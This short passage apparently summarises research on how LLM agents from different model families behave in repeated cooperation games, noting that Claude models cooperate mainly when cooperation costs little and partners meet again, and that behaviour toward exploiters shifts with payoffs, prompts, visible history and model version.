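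Claude models tend to cooperate mainly when cooperation requires giving up little and partners meet again. Knowing that an agent runs on Claude, Gemini or Llama gives some idea of how it will treat exploiters, but this can change with the payoffs, the prompt, the history it can see and the model version.
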